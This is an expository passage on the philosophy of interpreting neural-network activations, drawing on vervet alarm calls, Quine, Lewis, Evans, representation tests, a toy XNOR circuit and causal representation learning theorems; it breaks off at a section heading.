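A researcher can match known text with unknown signs by running a neural network on any sentence and recording the activations, which is far easier than laying mines. But the match is weaker than in codebreaking. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, because its recipient has to be able to recover it, while an activation in the middle of a network may contain only part of the sentence, or a preparation for the next word. The codebreakers also knew that the original messages were in German, and once they had the day's settings they could read messages on any subject. A network's activations may not encode a language at all.

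### Monkeys and loudspeakers

Researchers could not assume that the alarm calls of vervet monkeys hid a language either. To test what the calls do, Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler studied three groups of wild vervets in Amboseli National Park in Kenya for 14 months in the late 1970s, including 1,500 hours of systematic observation. They described the work in *Monkey Responses to Three Different Alarm Calls* (1980). They recorded more than 100 alarm calls and noted which monkey had called, what had set the call off and how nearby monkeys reacted. The monkeys gave different calls to leopards, eagles and snakes.

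Observation alone couldn't show that listeners were responding to the calls, since they might have seen the predator themselves. So Seyfarth and colleagues hid a loudspeaker, waited until no predator was around, and filmed the monkeys before and after playing a recorded call. Leopard calls made them run into trees, eagle calls made them look up, and snake calls made them look down. This showed that the call by itself was enough to cause the response. In the previous section's terms, this was a patching experiment, because it inserted a signal from one situation into another.

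The result fits several readings of the eagle call. The call might mean "eagle", "danger from above" or "look up", or it might express a particular kind of fear that makes monkeys check the sky. Many people nonetheless took the result to show that the calls work like words for predators.

Further experiments can rule some of these out. A vervet on the ground may run into a bush when it hears an eagle alarm call, while one in a tree may come down, so the call can't be an order to make one fixed movement. It could still be an order to do whatever protects you from an eagle. That order and the announcement "eagle!" would produce the same behaviour in any monkey trying to survive.

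Two biologists later proposed a more cautious term, "functional reference", which avoids claims about what goes on in the animals' heads. A call has functional reference if animals give it specifically to one kind of thing and listeners respond to it as they would to the thing itself, even without other clues. Playback can check the second condition but not the first, which is about when animals produce the call.

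Price, Wadewitz and colleagues, including Seyfarth and Cheney, checked the first test in *Vervets revisited* (2015). They measured the sound of the calls and used a statistical procedure to sort them by the situation that had prompted them. The procedure correctly sorted 98.7% of 235 calls that females had given to the three kinds of predator. But vervets also make similar sounds when they fight. When the researchers included those, accuracy fell to 71.4%, and the procedure sometimes confused calls given in fights with calls given to eagles or snakes. Only the females' calls to leopards and other ground predators were clearly specific to their cause.

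The playback result still holds after the wider comparison, since listeners run, look up or look down at the right calls. But the comparison undermines inferring a call's meaning from that response. Fischer (2016), in *Primate vocal production and the riddle of language evolution*, finds the use of similar calls in fights hard to reconcile with the idea that calls stand for objects. A call could instead reflect an internal state that both snakes and hostile neighbours cause, and listeners could work out the rest from the situation. Price and colleagues suggest something similar for the snake call.

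Playback experiments have done better at showing which calls belong together. Researchers can play one call repeatedly until the monkeys stop reacting, then switch to a different one. If the monkeys still don't react, they probably treat the two as carrying the same information. Price and colleagues cite such experiments, in which vervets that had got used to one call also ignored another that sounded different. Alice Kober made similar progress with Linear B by grouping signs before anyone could read them.

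### Quine's linguist

The American philosopher W. V. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that even asking speakers questions, which experimenters can't do with monkeys, is not enough to establish what they mean. He imagined a linguist among people whose language has no known relatives and no interpreters. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit" as a guess, then tests it by saying "gavagai?" in other situations and noting whether people agree.

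Quine called this radical translation. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The linguist's evidence is what speakers do, and in particular which sentences they would accept or reject in which circumstances.
2. Suppose the linguist has all of this evidence, including the answers speakers would give to questions nobody ever asks.
3. Speakers accept or reject whole sentences, so the evidence bears on single words only through the sentences that contain them.
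4. A translator who changes the translation of one word can make up for it by changing the translations of others, so that the sentences still fit the evidence.
5. Two translation manuals can therefore fit everything speakers would say and still disagree with each other.
6. There is no further fact about meaning that would make one of the manuals right and the other wrong.

Premise 2 matters most for the comparison with neural networks. It lets the linguist run unlimited experiments, so Quine's point does not depend on the linguist running out of time.

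To see how premise 4 works, suppose "gavagai" might mean either "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part" (a part still attached to the rabbit). Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at one of its parts. The linguist could instead point to an ear and then to a foot and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. If the speaker says yes, "rabbit" seems to be the right translation, because an ear and a foot are different parts. But the linguist has also guessed that a phrase in the question means "is the same as".

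| Expression | First manual | Second manual |
|---|---|---|
| "gavagai" | rabbit | undetached rabbit part |
| the phrase for sameness | is the same as | belongs to the same animal as |
| the question about the ear and the foot | Is this rabbit the same as that one? | Does this part belong to the same animal as that one? |
| the speaker's answer | yes | yes |

A harder test is to show speakers a brown rabbit with one white foot and ask whether it is a "white gavagai". If "gavagai" means a rabbit part, they should agree, since the foot is white. If they refuse, the second manual can survive by translating their word for "white" as "part of a white animal". The British philosopher Gareth Evans objected to such repairs in 1975. He thought a theory of meaning should explain why speakers use a compound phrase as they do, and that a manual patched after every test explains much less than one that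 translates the words as "white" and "rabbit".

This is a good reason to prefer the first manual, and Quine agreed that any sensible linguist would choose "rabbit". But he thought the choice reflected the linguist's own habits. English speakers naturally talk about whole animals, so they look for a word that means a whole animal.

The rabbit example also doesn't establish the full conclusion. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so is an undetached rabbit part, so the two manuals differ on what the word "gavagai" means but not on when the sentence "Gavagai!" is true. Quine thought that sentences about what everyone present can see were fairly safe to translate. For sentences about things nobody can see, he argued that two scientific theories can fit every possible observation and still contradict each other, in which case a translator could attribute either theory to a foreign scientist. Nobody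 has produced two complete rival manuals for a real language, though, so it is still unknown how much they could differ.

### From behaviour to the inside

In 1973 Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, changed the question from how to translate sentences to when they are true. Davidson's interpreter notices, for example, that German speakers tend to accept "Es regnet" when it is raining nearby, and takes the sentence to be true in just those conditions. But a speaker may accept it on a dry day, either because it means something else or because they mistakenly believe it is raining. So the interpreter has to work out beliefs and meanings together. Davidson's solution, known as the principle of charity, was to choose meanings that make speakers mostly right and consistent. More than one interpretation can still fit, but Davidson thought this no more troubling than the choice between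 Fahrenheit and Celsius.

David Lewis replied a year later with a version in which the interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including what happens inside him. From these facts, the interpreter must work out what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, treats access to internal facts as the important difference from Davidson, whose interpreter had only behaviour to go on.

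We can't work out what Karl believes from the physical facts about him alone, so Lewis added principles that connect the two. For instance, Karl should mostly believe what someone with his experience would have reason to believe, and his actions should make sense given his beliefs and desires. Lewis expected these principles to leave only minor uncertainty. He said that if someone proved they allowed two quite different solutions, that would show we had not yet found all the principles.

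Chalmers proposes a third version, for computers, which starts from the computational facts. For a neural network, these are its structure, weights (the multipliers set by training), activations, inputs and outputs, and history. Chalmers would also include relevant facts about its surroundings. Lewis knew that nobody could have complete knowledge of Karl's brain, but researchers can come close to complete knowledge of a network and can also find out what it would do under other conditions.

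Chalmers wants to use these facts to keep a log of what a system thinks. A chess program's log might record the goal of winning, then 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win. Labels on features are not enough for this, because "kill humans" and "don't kill humans" involve the same concepts, and a system that expects a war is very different from one that wants to start one.

Producing such a log from computational facts requires a theory of what makes an internal state a belief or a goal about one thing rather than another. Chalmers says nobody has a complete one. Theories based on what a state is used for can handle abstract ideas such as addition, but they often don't settle which of several meanings a state has. So researchers have something close to the physical knowledge that Lewis imagined, but no agreed way to derive meanings from it.

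### A language with a hundred sentences

Access to internal workings can still settle some questions that no amount of conversation could. Evans gave the best-known example in a 1981 essay, *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge*. He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates (words such as "bald" or "happy" that describe whatever the name refers to). Each sentence joins one name to one predicate, so there are 100 possible sentences.

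Two theories could describe what a speaker of this language knows. On the list theory, the speaker has learned 100 separate rules, one for each sentence. On the parts theory, the speaker has learned ten rules for names, ten for predicates and one for combining them, 21 in total. Both theories give every sentence the same meaning, so a speaker of each kind would answer every question in the language identically, and a linguist who only asked questions could not tell them apart.

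They would learn differently, however. Suppose both speakers meet an eleventh name for the first time, in the sentence "Zoe is bald", and learn what that sentence means. The parts speaker can now understand "Zoe is happy" and the other eight sentences about Zoe. The list speaker has to learn each of them separately.

The two speakers would also forget differently. If the parts speaker forgets what the name "Anna" stands for, he loses all ten sentences about Anna at once, while the list speaker can lose "Anna is bald" and keep "Anna is happy". If brain injuries regularly removed whole sets of sentences that shared a name or a predicate, that would be good evidence for the parts theory, though not proof, because an injury might destroy ten separate rules that happened to be stored side by side. Evans therefore thought the decisive evidence would be a causal explanation of how the speaker understands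 sentences, which would show whether one shared state is involved in understanding all ten.

With a neural network, researchers can look for that shared state directly, without waiting for an injury. If they suspect that a certain activation carries the name "Anna", they can replace it with the one for "Ben" and see whether all ten sentences change their subject. This tests whether the sentences depend on the same state, although some of the problems from the previous section remain, such as other components compensating for the damage.

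Evans assumed that everyone knew what the 100 sentences meant, and asked only whether the speaker builds those meanings out of smaller units. If nobody knew what the sentences meant, his experiments would still reveal ten states of one kind and ten of another. A researcher would then know that one state appears in all ten sentences of a set, but not that it stands for Anna.

Even knowing when every sentence is true would not quite settle what the parts stand for. Suppose the ten people named in the language sit around a table, facing inwards. On the ordinary reading, "Anna" stands for Anna and "bald" for being bald. On a rival reading, every name stands for the person to the left of its usual bearer, and "bald" applies to anyone whose right-hand neighbour is bald. "Anna is bald" is then about the person to Anna's left, and it is true if that person's right-hand neighbour is bald. That neighbour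 is Anna, so the sentence is true in exactly the same circumstances as on the ordinary reading.

The same substitution works for all 100 sentences. The rival reading also has 21 rules and predicts the same patterns of learning and loss, so removing or swapping states inside the speaker can't favour either reading. Quine used similar substitutions to argue that fixing the truth of every sentence does not fix what a word refers to.

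The state for "Anna" usually becomes active because of Anna, not because of whoever sits next to her. This seems a very good reason to reject the rival reading, but it relies on tracing the state's connection outwards to the people at the table, and it supports the ordinary reading only if a name generally stands for whatever normally activates it.

### When all the physical facts are in

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued against Quine that translation was no worse off than physics, since any scientific theory goes beyond the evidence for it. Quine replied in 1969 that translation has an additional problem, because rival translations would still be possible even if physicists settled on one theory and we knew the whole truth about nature. He later explained that by "no fact of the matter" he meant that rival translation manuals were compatible with the same arrangement of elementary particles.

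If he was right, unlimited access to a brain or a network doesn't solve the problem, because its internal states are among the physical facts he had already allowed for. He could accept that Anna activates the state for "Anna" and still deny that this fact settles what the name means. On his view, a translator who takes names to stand for their normal causes is following a sensible policy. For Lewis, a principle like that could be part of what it is for a word to have a meaning. The physical facts, together with the right principles, would then settle what the word means.

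More experiments on a system's internals won't decide between Quine and Lewis, because they disagree about what would follow from a complete set of results. The dispute matters less for some questions than for others. A system that expects a war and one that wants a war should behave differently when offered a way to prevent it, so an experiment can help tell them apart. No experiment of that kind will show whether a word refers to rabbits or to undetached rabbit parts.

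## Meaning from causal role

Lewis was more hopeful than Quine, because he thought many words get their meaning from causes and effects. A state's causal role consists of what causes it and what it causes, so on his view anyone who discovers the role may also have discovered what to call the state. Interventions are the best tool for discovering causal roles, so if Lewis was right, they may also be a tool for reading neural networks.

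### The detective's story

Lewis explained the idea with a murder mystery in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972). A detective tells the people gathered in a drawing room that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. Seventeen years ago, X was Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda. Last week, Y and Z met in a bar in Reading. On Tuesday night, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and seventeen minutes later X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room. Nobody in the room knows who X, Y and Z are, and the detective doesn't say, but they can all follow the story because they understand the other words.

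Suppose the audience then learns that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people. They have to conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard. Lewis stressed that they deduce this, rather than adopting it because it makes for a simpler account of the crime.

If T[X, Y, Z] is the whole story, replacing the three names with blanks gives a condition, T[x, y, z], made up entirely of words the audience already understood. That gives the new names a joint definition:

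(X, Y, Z) = the only triple (x, y, z) that makes T[x, y, z] true

The old words needn't describe things that anyone can observe, as Lewis (1970) pointed out in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*. They only have to be words that people have somehow come to understand.

Lewis applied the same method to a machine whose internal states people know only through rules about its inputs and outputs. A turnstile is a simple case:

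| | Someone pushes the bar | Someone inserts a coin |
|---|---|---|
| State P | Nothing happens | The state changes to Q |
| State Q | One person gets through, and the state changes to P | Nothing happens |

Anyone who reads this table will want to call P "locked" and Q "unlocked". Even a person whose language had no word for "locked" could get the idea from it. An engineer might then open the turnstile, find a bolt, and show by moving it that the bar turns only when the bolt is up. The reasoning would go like this:

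1. "Locked" means the state in which pushing the bar does nothing until someone inserts a coin.
2. Experiments show that the turnstile is in that state exactly when the bolt is down.
3. So the turnstile is locked exactly when the bolt is down.

This is probably the best argument that interventions can reveal meaning. Step 2 is a causal question that experiments can answer, and the conclusion then follows without further decisions about how to translate.

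The argument needs the role to pick out one thing. If the detective's story were true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard and also of Green, White and Scarlet, Lewis was inclined to say that the story would be false and that X, Y and Z would name nobody. He thought scientists could reasonably hope to avoid such ties. A more detailed story leaves less room for a second set of people to fit it, though it also raises the risk that nobody does. (If the detective has only got a time slightly wrong, the names go to whoever comes closest.)

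Lewis's hope depended on holding the meanings of the old words fixed. John Winnie had offered a proof that more than one set of things always fits a scientific theory. Lewis accepted the proof but replied that Winnie had let some of the old words change meaning from one set to the next.

### When a state represents something

A state can have a causal role without being about anything. A loose cable changes what a computer does, but it isn't right or wrong about the world. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, took three conditions that philosophers widely accept for saying that a state represents a property, and worked out how to test them in a language model:

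1. Information: the state carries information about the property.
2. Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation: the state could get the property wrong.

In one of Harding's examples, BERT, an early language model from Google, fills the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us". BERT gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave", possibly because its activations represent "man" as singular.

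To test for information, researchers train a probe, a small program that predicts the property from the activation, on examples that people have labelled. The amount of information is the uncertainty that the activation removes:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

*Z* is the property and *h* is the activation. H(Z) is our uncertainty about the property before we know the activation, and H(Z | h) is our uncertainty afterward. If singular and plural are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit. If knowing the activation leaves 0.2 bits of uncertainty, the activation carries 0.8 bits of information about the property. A probe's average error, measured in the same units, can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so a successful probe puts a lower bound on the information the activation carries.

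Researchers test for use with a careful kind of ablation, in which they remove the information about number and check whether the model does worse. They have to hide this information from every plausible probe, because later layers may read the activation differently from the probe the researchers trained. They also have to leave other information intact. If their edit also damaged information about the sentence's grammatical structure, the model might fail for that reason, and they would wrongly conclude that it had been using the information about number. Harding accepts that real experiments can only approximate these requirements.

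Researchers can test for misrepresentation by starting from a model's mistake. In another of Harding's made-up examples, BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, supposedly because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. Researchers could edit the activation until the probes classify the word as a noun. If BERT then classified the sentence as grammatical, that would support the explanation, because the edit could easily have left BERT's classification unchanged.

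Philosophers use different lists of conditions for representation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four that are jointly sufficient, and the possibility of error is not one of them. A state represents something if it carries information about it, the system can exploit that information, doing so makes the system's behaviour robust, and the state is part of the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman also denies that representation has to lead to success. A map of Toronto still represents Toronto even if its owner always holds it the wrong way round and reliably gets lost. The map also carries information about the printer's ink, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nobody uses that information to find their way.

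Both lists require causal evidence, which interventions can supply. But every test in them starts from a property that somebody has already thought of.

### A circuit that compares two pairs

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) apply Harding's conditions to a circuit small enough to work through by hand. The circuit solves a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The child sees two pairs of things, such as two shapes and two faces, and has to say whether the pairs are alike. They are alike if the items match in both pairs or in neither.

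The circuit has four inputs. A1 and A2 stand for the shapes, say with 1 for a diamond and 0 for a circle. A3 and A4 stand for the faces, with 1 for a smile and 0 for a frown. It is built from XNOR gates, which output 1 if their two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ:

B1 = XNOR(A1, A2)

B2 = XNOR(A3, A4)

C = XNOR(B1, B2)

The output C is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Suppose the child sees two diamonds, a frown and a smile. The inputs are then 1, 1, 0, 1. After an ordinary run, a researcher repeats the run but forces B2 to be 1:

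| | A1, A2 | A3, A4 | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 ("no") |
| B2 forced to 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 ("yes") |

The inputs are the same in both runs, and the faces still differ, but the circuit now gives the same answer as it would if they matched.

B2 meets all three conditions for representing that the faces match. It carries the information, since over all sixteen possible inputs it is 1 exactly when A3 equals A4. The circuit uses the information, since changing B2 always changes C. B2 can also be wrong. In the forced run, it has the value for matching faces, so the circuit gives the wrong answer.

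The experiments also rule out other labels. B2 can't mean "the first face is smiling", because it is 1 when both faces frown. It can't mean "the answer is yes", because when the shapes differ and both faces smile, B2 is 1 but the answer is "no". Geiger and colleagues suggest how to narrow the label further in a child who has solved the puzzle with faces. If the child can tell an up arrow from a down arrow but fails the puzzle when arrows replace the faces, the child's version of B2 represents at most sameness within a limited range of things.

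The same reasoning applies to a neural network. Geiger and colleagues describe a small one in which two units compare the faces. One outputs A3 − A4 when that is positive and 0 otherwise, and the other does the same with A4 − A3. Matching faces make both units output 0, while a frown and a smile make them output 0 and 1. So B2 corresponds to whether the two outputs are equal, and neither unit alone represents sameness. With the frown and smile, setting the second unit to 0 has the same effect as forcing B2 to 1.

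Networks that learn from examples are less tidy. In one that had learned this puzzle, researchers found nothing like B1 or B2 in the individual units, and found them only after rotating the axes of its activation space. Rotation is a modest adjustment, but a proof shows that if any adjustment is allowed, almost any network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. Geiger and colleagues accept the proof and reply that a good explanation must also predict what the network does with new inputs.

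Trained networks also make mistakes, and these are a problem for the third condition. Imagine a network that behaves just like the circuit, except that one pair of different faces puts it into the state that normally goes with matching faces. It seems natural to say that the network has misrepresented the pair. But the network also perfectly fits a slightly different circuit, whose version of B2 is 1 for matching faces and for that one pair. On this description, the network has made no mistake.

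Geiger and colleagues think there can be good reasons to prefer the simpler circuit, such as that simple algorithms may be more useful for prediction. They acknowledge that misrepresentation seems to depend on being able to prefer a possibly less accurate description. So even here, with every input labelled, the researcher needs a standard of good explanation before an experiment can show that a state is wrong.

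### The same circuit without labels

The argument about B2 relied on knowing that A3 and A4 stand for faces. Geiger and colleagues explicitly assume that the inputs and outputs already have meanings, and they set aside the question of where those meanings come from. Without that assumption, a researcher could still see all the wiring and set any part of the circuit to any value, but would not know what A1 to A4 or C stand for.

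The two pairs then become interchangeable, because the three equations stay the same if we exchange A1 with A3, A2 with A4, and B1 with B2. Every experiment on one half of the circuit has a counterpart on the other with the same result. The researcher can still tell B1 and B2 apart by their position, but no experiment can show that one of them concerns shapes and the other faces. Lewis would say that names introduced only through this causal structure don't name anything, because two assignments fit equally well.

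It also becomes unclear which value of B2 means "same". An XNOR gate gives the same output if we flip both of its inputs:

| B1, B2 | C | B1, B2 after flipping both | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |

Even a researcher who knows that C = 1 means "yes" can't tell from the output whether B2 = 1 means that the faces match or that they differ. They have to look instead at what causes B2. B2 is 1 when the signals on A3 and A4 are equal, so B2 = 1 seems to mean "same".

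That follows only if both inputs use the same code. Suppose 1 stands for a smile on A3 but for a frown on A4. Equal signals now mean the expressions differ, so B2 = 1 means "different". If the designer has also reversed the code on one of the two inputs for shapes, B1 = 1 means "different" as well, and C still gives the right answer to every puzzle. The wiring and the result of every intervention are unchanged, but B2 has the opposite meaning.

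No intervention on the circuit can distinguish between 128 ways of attaching the original labels. Each of the four inputs has two values, which can be matched to their meanings in two ways, giving 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 codes. The meanings of the values of B1, B2 and C then follow. We can also swap the inputs within the first pair, swap those within the second, and swap the pairs themselves, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 arrangements and 16 × 8 = 128 readings in all. Learning what C = 1 means leaves 64 readings, and B2's meaning is reversed in half of them. Learning what all four inputs stand for leaves one.

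A table can be ambiguous even without symmetry. The turnstile's table has no symmetry, since its two states behave differently and so do its two inputs, but it also describes an old film camera. Pushing the bar corresponds to pressing the shutter, inserting a coin to winding the film, and one person getting through to the camera taking a picture. Pressing the shutter does nothing until someone winds the film, and then it takes one picture. A researcher who had the table without its labels would know exactly how the two states differ, but not whether they belonged to a turnstile or a camera.

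### Hidden variables behind a picture

Researchers in causal representation learning, a branch of machine learning, have proved theorems about a similar limit. They study whether a program given only data, such as pictures, can recover the hidden variables that produced them, and how much intervening on those variables helps.

*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of pictures of two balls. Four hidden numbers, the horizontal position and height of each ball, determine each picture. The first ball's position influences the second's. In one batch, an intervention holds the second ball's height constant while the other three numbers vary.

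They assume that the picture is a polynomial function of the four numbers, built from their powers and products, and that two different arrangements never give the same picture. The program has to find four numbers of its own from which a polynomial of the same degree can rebuild every picture. Ahuja and colleagues prove that each of these must be a weighted sum of the true numbers plus a constant. With *x₁* and *y₁* for the first ball and *x₂* and *y₂* for the second, each of the program's numbers has the form

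ẑ = a₁x₁ + a₂y₁ + a₃x₂ + e·y₂ + b

Now require one of the program's numbers to stay constant throughout the special batch. In those pictures *y₂* is constant, but *x₁*, *y₁* and *x₂* keep changing. So ẑ can stay constant only if their weights *a₁*, *a₂* and *a₃* are all zero, which leaves

ẑ = e·y₂ + b

The program has isolated the second ball's height without information about which number the intervention held still. But it can't determine the scale *e* or the shift *b*. If *e* is −3 and *b* is 10, a height of 2 becomes 4 and a height of 5 becomes −5, and these values work just as well for the program as the true heights. With an intervention on each of the four hidden numbers, the program can recover all four in this sense, in an arbitrary order. Mathematicians call this recovery up to permutation, shift and scaling.

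Other theorems loosen the assumption about how the data arise. In *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) allow almost any smooth function from hidden variables to data, as long as different hidden values give different data. However, they assume that the hidden variables influence one another linearly, with random variation that follows a bell curve. If every variable undergoes at least one perfect intervention, meaning one that cuts it off from its usual causes, a program can recover the variables up to permutation and scaling. They point out that nothing better is possible in this setting, since nobody observes the hidden variables. If the interventions only alter the influence of a variable's causes, the theorem guarantees only that a program can recover which variables lie upstream of which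 others.

von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, drop the assumption that the influences are linear. They show that two different perfect interventions on each variable are enough if the program knows how many variables there are and which pairs of datasets come from interventions on the same variable. The scale of each variable may now be stretched unevenly, as if someone had redrawn a ruler with its marks in the right order but at irregular distances. The order of the variables is also arbitrary, except that any reordering has to preserve the pattern of causes.

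They also prove that further interventions can't remove this remaining ambiguity. For every intervention on the true variables, there is one on the rescaled and reordered variables that affects equally few of them and produces the same data. In one of their examples, two variables both influence a third (V1 → V3 ← V2), the same shape as B1 → C ← B2. The causal pattern doesn't show which of the first two is V1. However, the strength of each causal influence is the same in every solution, so the program does learn something definite about how the variables are related.

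In decipherment terms, these theorems are about finding units. A program given only pixels would recover four separate quantities and a chart of how they affect one another. Someone has to look at the pictures while one of those quantities changes to learn that it is the height of a ball.

The theorems don't apply directly to ablation or patching, because their interventions act on the causes of the data. For example, someone moves a ball, and the program sees a new picture. Patching an activation changes something inside the network but leaves the world it was trained on unchanged. Researchers can also see the activations, whereas the variables in the theorems are hidden. So the theorems neither guarantee that patching will find a network's variables nor prove that it can't name them. Changing one fact in a prompt and watching the activations is a closer match, but researchers can rarely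 change one underlying variable in a prompt and be sure that its other causes and effects remain as the theorems require.

### Readable text at both ends

Researchers who study language models can read both the prompt and the answer, so they are like someone who knows what the circuit's inputs and outputs stand for. In Lewis's terms, they start with all the words of a human language as old vocabulary, which they can use to describe the causal role of a state.

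Researchers can describe what activates the "Texas" features from the Dallas experiment, and what those features affect, entirely in words that people already understand. On Lewis's view, if one group of features has that causal role, the description is enough to name it. The label "the place governed from Austin" would work equally well, but that needn't matter, since it picks out the same place as "Texas".

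States deep inside the network are harder to read because their nearest causes and effects are other unread states. With Lewis's method, researchers could define many of these states at once through their relations to one another, provided that enough of the relations lead back to readable text. The detective's audience similarly identified X, Y and Z together, and could not have identified X without the parts of the story about Y and Z. Each link to text rules out some rival readings, as each labelled input did in the circuit.

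Readable text still only partly determines what a state means, in part because a causal role includes both causes and effects. Imagine a state that becomes active when a text mentions smoke and that makes the model write warnings. It could mean "there is smoke", judging by its causes, or "give a warning", judging by its effects. The vervets' eagle call raised the same difficulty. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) lists as an open question whether a state's content depends on its relation to inputs, to outputs or to something else.

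Researchers use the word "feature" in two senses. Sometimes it means something inside the network, such as a direction in activation space, and sometimes it means what the direction represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Interventions act on the direction, so a claim about the bridge needs a further principle that connects the two.

It is also unclear whether the states of a model that handles only text are about things or only about words. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, discusses a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually replies in place of one of the people. Its replies may be sensible, but it has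 never come across a coconut and cannot connect the signal "coconut" with one. Bender and Koller think a language model trained only on text is in the same position.

Some researchers answer that a model's states can mirror the world even if the model was trained only on text. In one experiment that Williams describes, researchers gave language models the names of colours and compared the resulting activations. Names of similar colours tended to produce similar activations, so the similarities among the activations partly matched those among the colours. Another group found that activations for later events lay further along a certain direction.

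Williams thinks such matches prove nothing alone, because with enough freedom almost any structure can be matched to almost any other. The match also has to explain how the model succeeds at some task. If writing about colours has the same structure as the colours themselves, the model may be using the structure of the writing and match the colours only as a side effect. Williams concludes that text-only models might represent the outside world, and that further experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

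Whether a model represents Texas or only how people use the word "Texas" may make little practical difference to a researcher labeling a feature, who will write "Texas" either way. In both cases the label comes from a reader of English who already knows what the word stands for. Interventions on a language model can therefore do much of what a bilingual does, because the model's inputs and outputs are in a language the researcher already knows.

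### Inputs that nobody can read

Inputs other than text can also anchor an interpretation if people understand them. A photograph works for anyone who can see, and a list of temperatures works for anyone who knows where the thermometers are. Interpretation is harder when a network is trained to predict the next signal in a sequence that nobody has interpreted, such as recordings of an animal whose calls nobody understands yet.

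Researchers could run every experiment described so far on such a network. They might find a state that is active when two stretches of signal are identical, and show that the network uses it to predict what comes next. They could then correctly say that the state represents a repetition. Descriptions of repetition, order, number and position need no outside evidence because they concern only the pattern of the signals. But if the repeated signal meant "shark", no intervention on the network could show it. The researchers would need outside evidence, as Ventris did when he used Cretan place names to decipher Linear B.

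The remaining way to get names is to match the unlabelled structure to one that already has labels. In 2017 researchers at Facebook did this with words. They gave a program one cloud of points for English words and another for Spanish words, positioned by how people use them, but no dictionary. By rotating one cloud until it fitted the other, the program translated about four in five of the test words correctly. In a test the next year, the same method got almost nothing right between English and Finnish. In 2025 a group at Cornell translated the lists of numbers that one model produces for whole passages into those of another model, without using any pairs of lists known to represent the same passage. The closest results had a similarity of 0.92 to the correct lists, where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction. Researchers might label an unread network by matching it to a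 labelled one, but only if the structure is asymmetric. Even a perfect match would leave B1 and B2 interchangeable, because the circuit fits onto itself with the two swapped. The labelled structure also has to be about the same things as the unlabelled one, or a turnstile could get the labels of a camera.

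## Several explanations that pass the same interventions

The wiring of the circuit that compares two pairs was given, so the only open question was what its parts stood for. Researchers studying a trained network have to propose the wiring too. They choose some variables, say where in the activations each one sits, and test the proposal by intervening. The evidence identifies a single proposal only if no other can pass the same tests; otherwise it identifies only the set of proposals that can. This is the problem of identifiability, and it casts doubt on using interventions to find the units, the task for which they have seemed best suited.

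### Matching a network to an algorithm

An algorithm, for this purpose, is a handful of variables with rules that connect them, like B1, B2 and C. It is a causal abstraction of a network if researchers get the same result whether they intervene on the network and then translate its state, or translate first and then intervene on the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues write the condition roughly like this:

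τ(Run(network after *i*)) = Run(algorithm after ω(*i*))

Here *i* is an intervention on the network, ω(*i*) is the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ turns the network's state into values for the algorithm's variables.

In a trained network a variable rarely has a neuron to itself. Researchers therefore start with an alignment map, φ, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activation *h* as a new list of numbers. They reserve part of the new list for each variable. To patch variable B, they take its part from a run on another input (the source), leave the rest as it was in the run they are changing (the base), and map the result back:

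h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base) with B's part taken from φ(h_source))

The later layers then run from h′. Interchange-intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the score over many such experiments:

IIA = (patched runs in which the network gives the algorithm's answer) / (all patched runs)

The map can do a surprising amount of the work. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit for the puzzle with the shapes and faces. One of its parts, D1, is 1 if the shapes match, but nothing later uses D1. Another, D2, works out the whole answer from all four inputs at once, and the output C copies D2. No part of this circuit compares the faces by themselves. Now apply the following map:

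B1 = D1

B2 = XNOR(D1, D2)

In every ordinary run, B2 is 1 exactly when the faces match. Here is what happens when a researcher patches it:

| | D1 | D2 | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: two diamonds, a frown and a smile | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | "no" |
| Source: a circle and a diamond, two smiles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | "no" |
| Base with B2 from the source | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | "yes" |

Both original runs end in "no" and the patched run ends in "yes", as the original algorithm predicts for matching shapes and matching faces. Every other patch also gives the predicted output, so the IIA is 100%. The patches succeed because translating back computes the answer from B1 and B2 and writes it into D2. A researcher who saw only the score would think that the circuit compares the faces separately.

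### Every explanation of a tiny network

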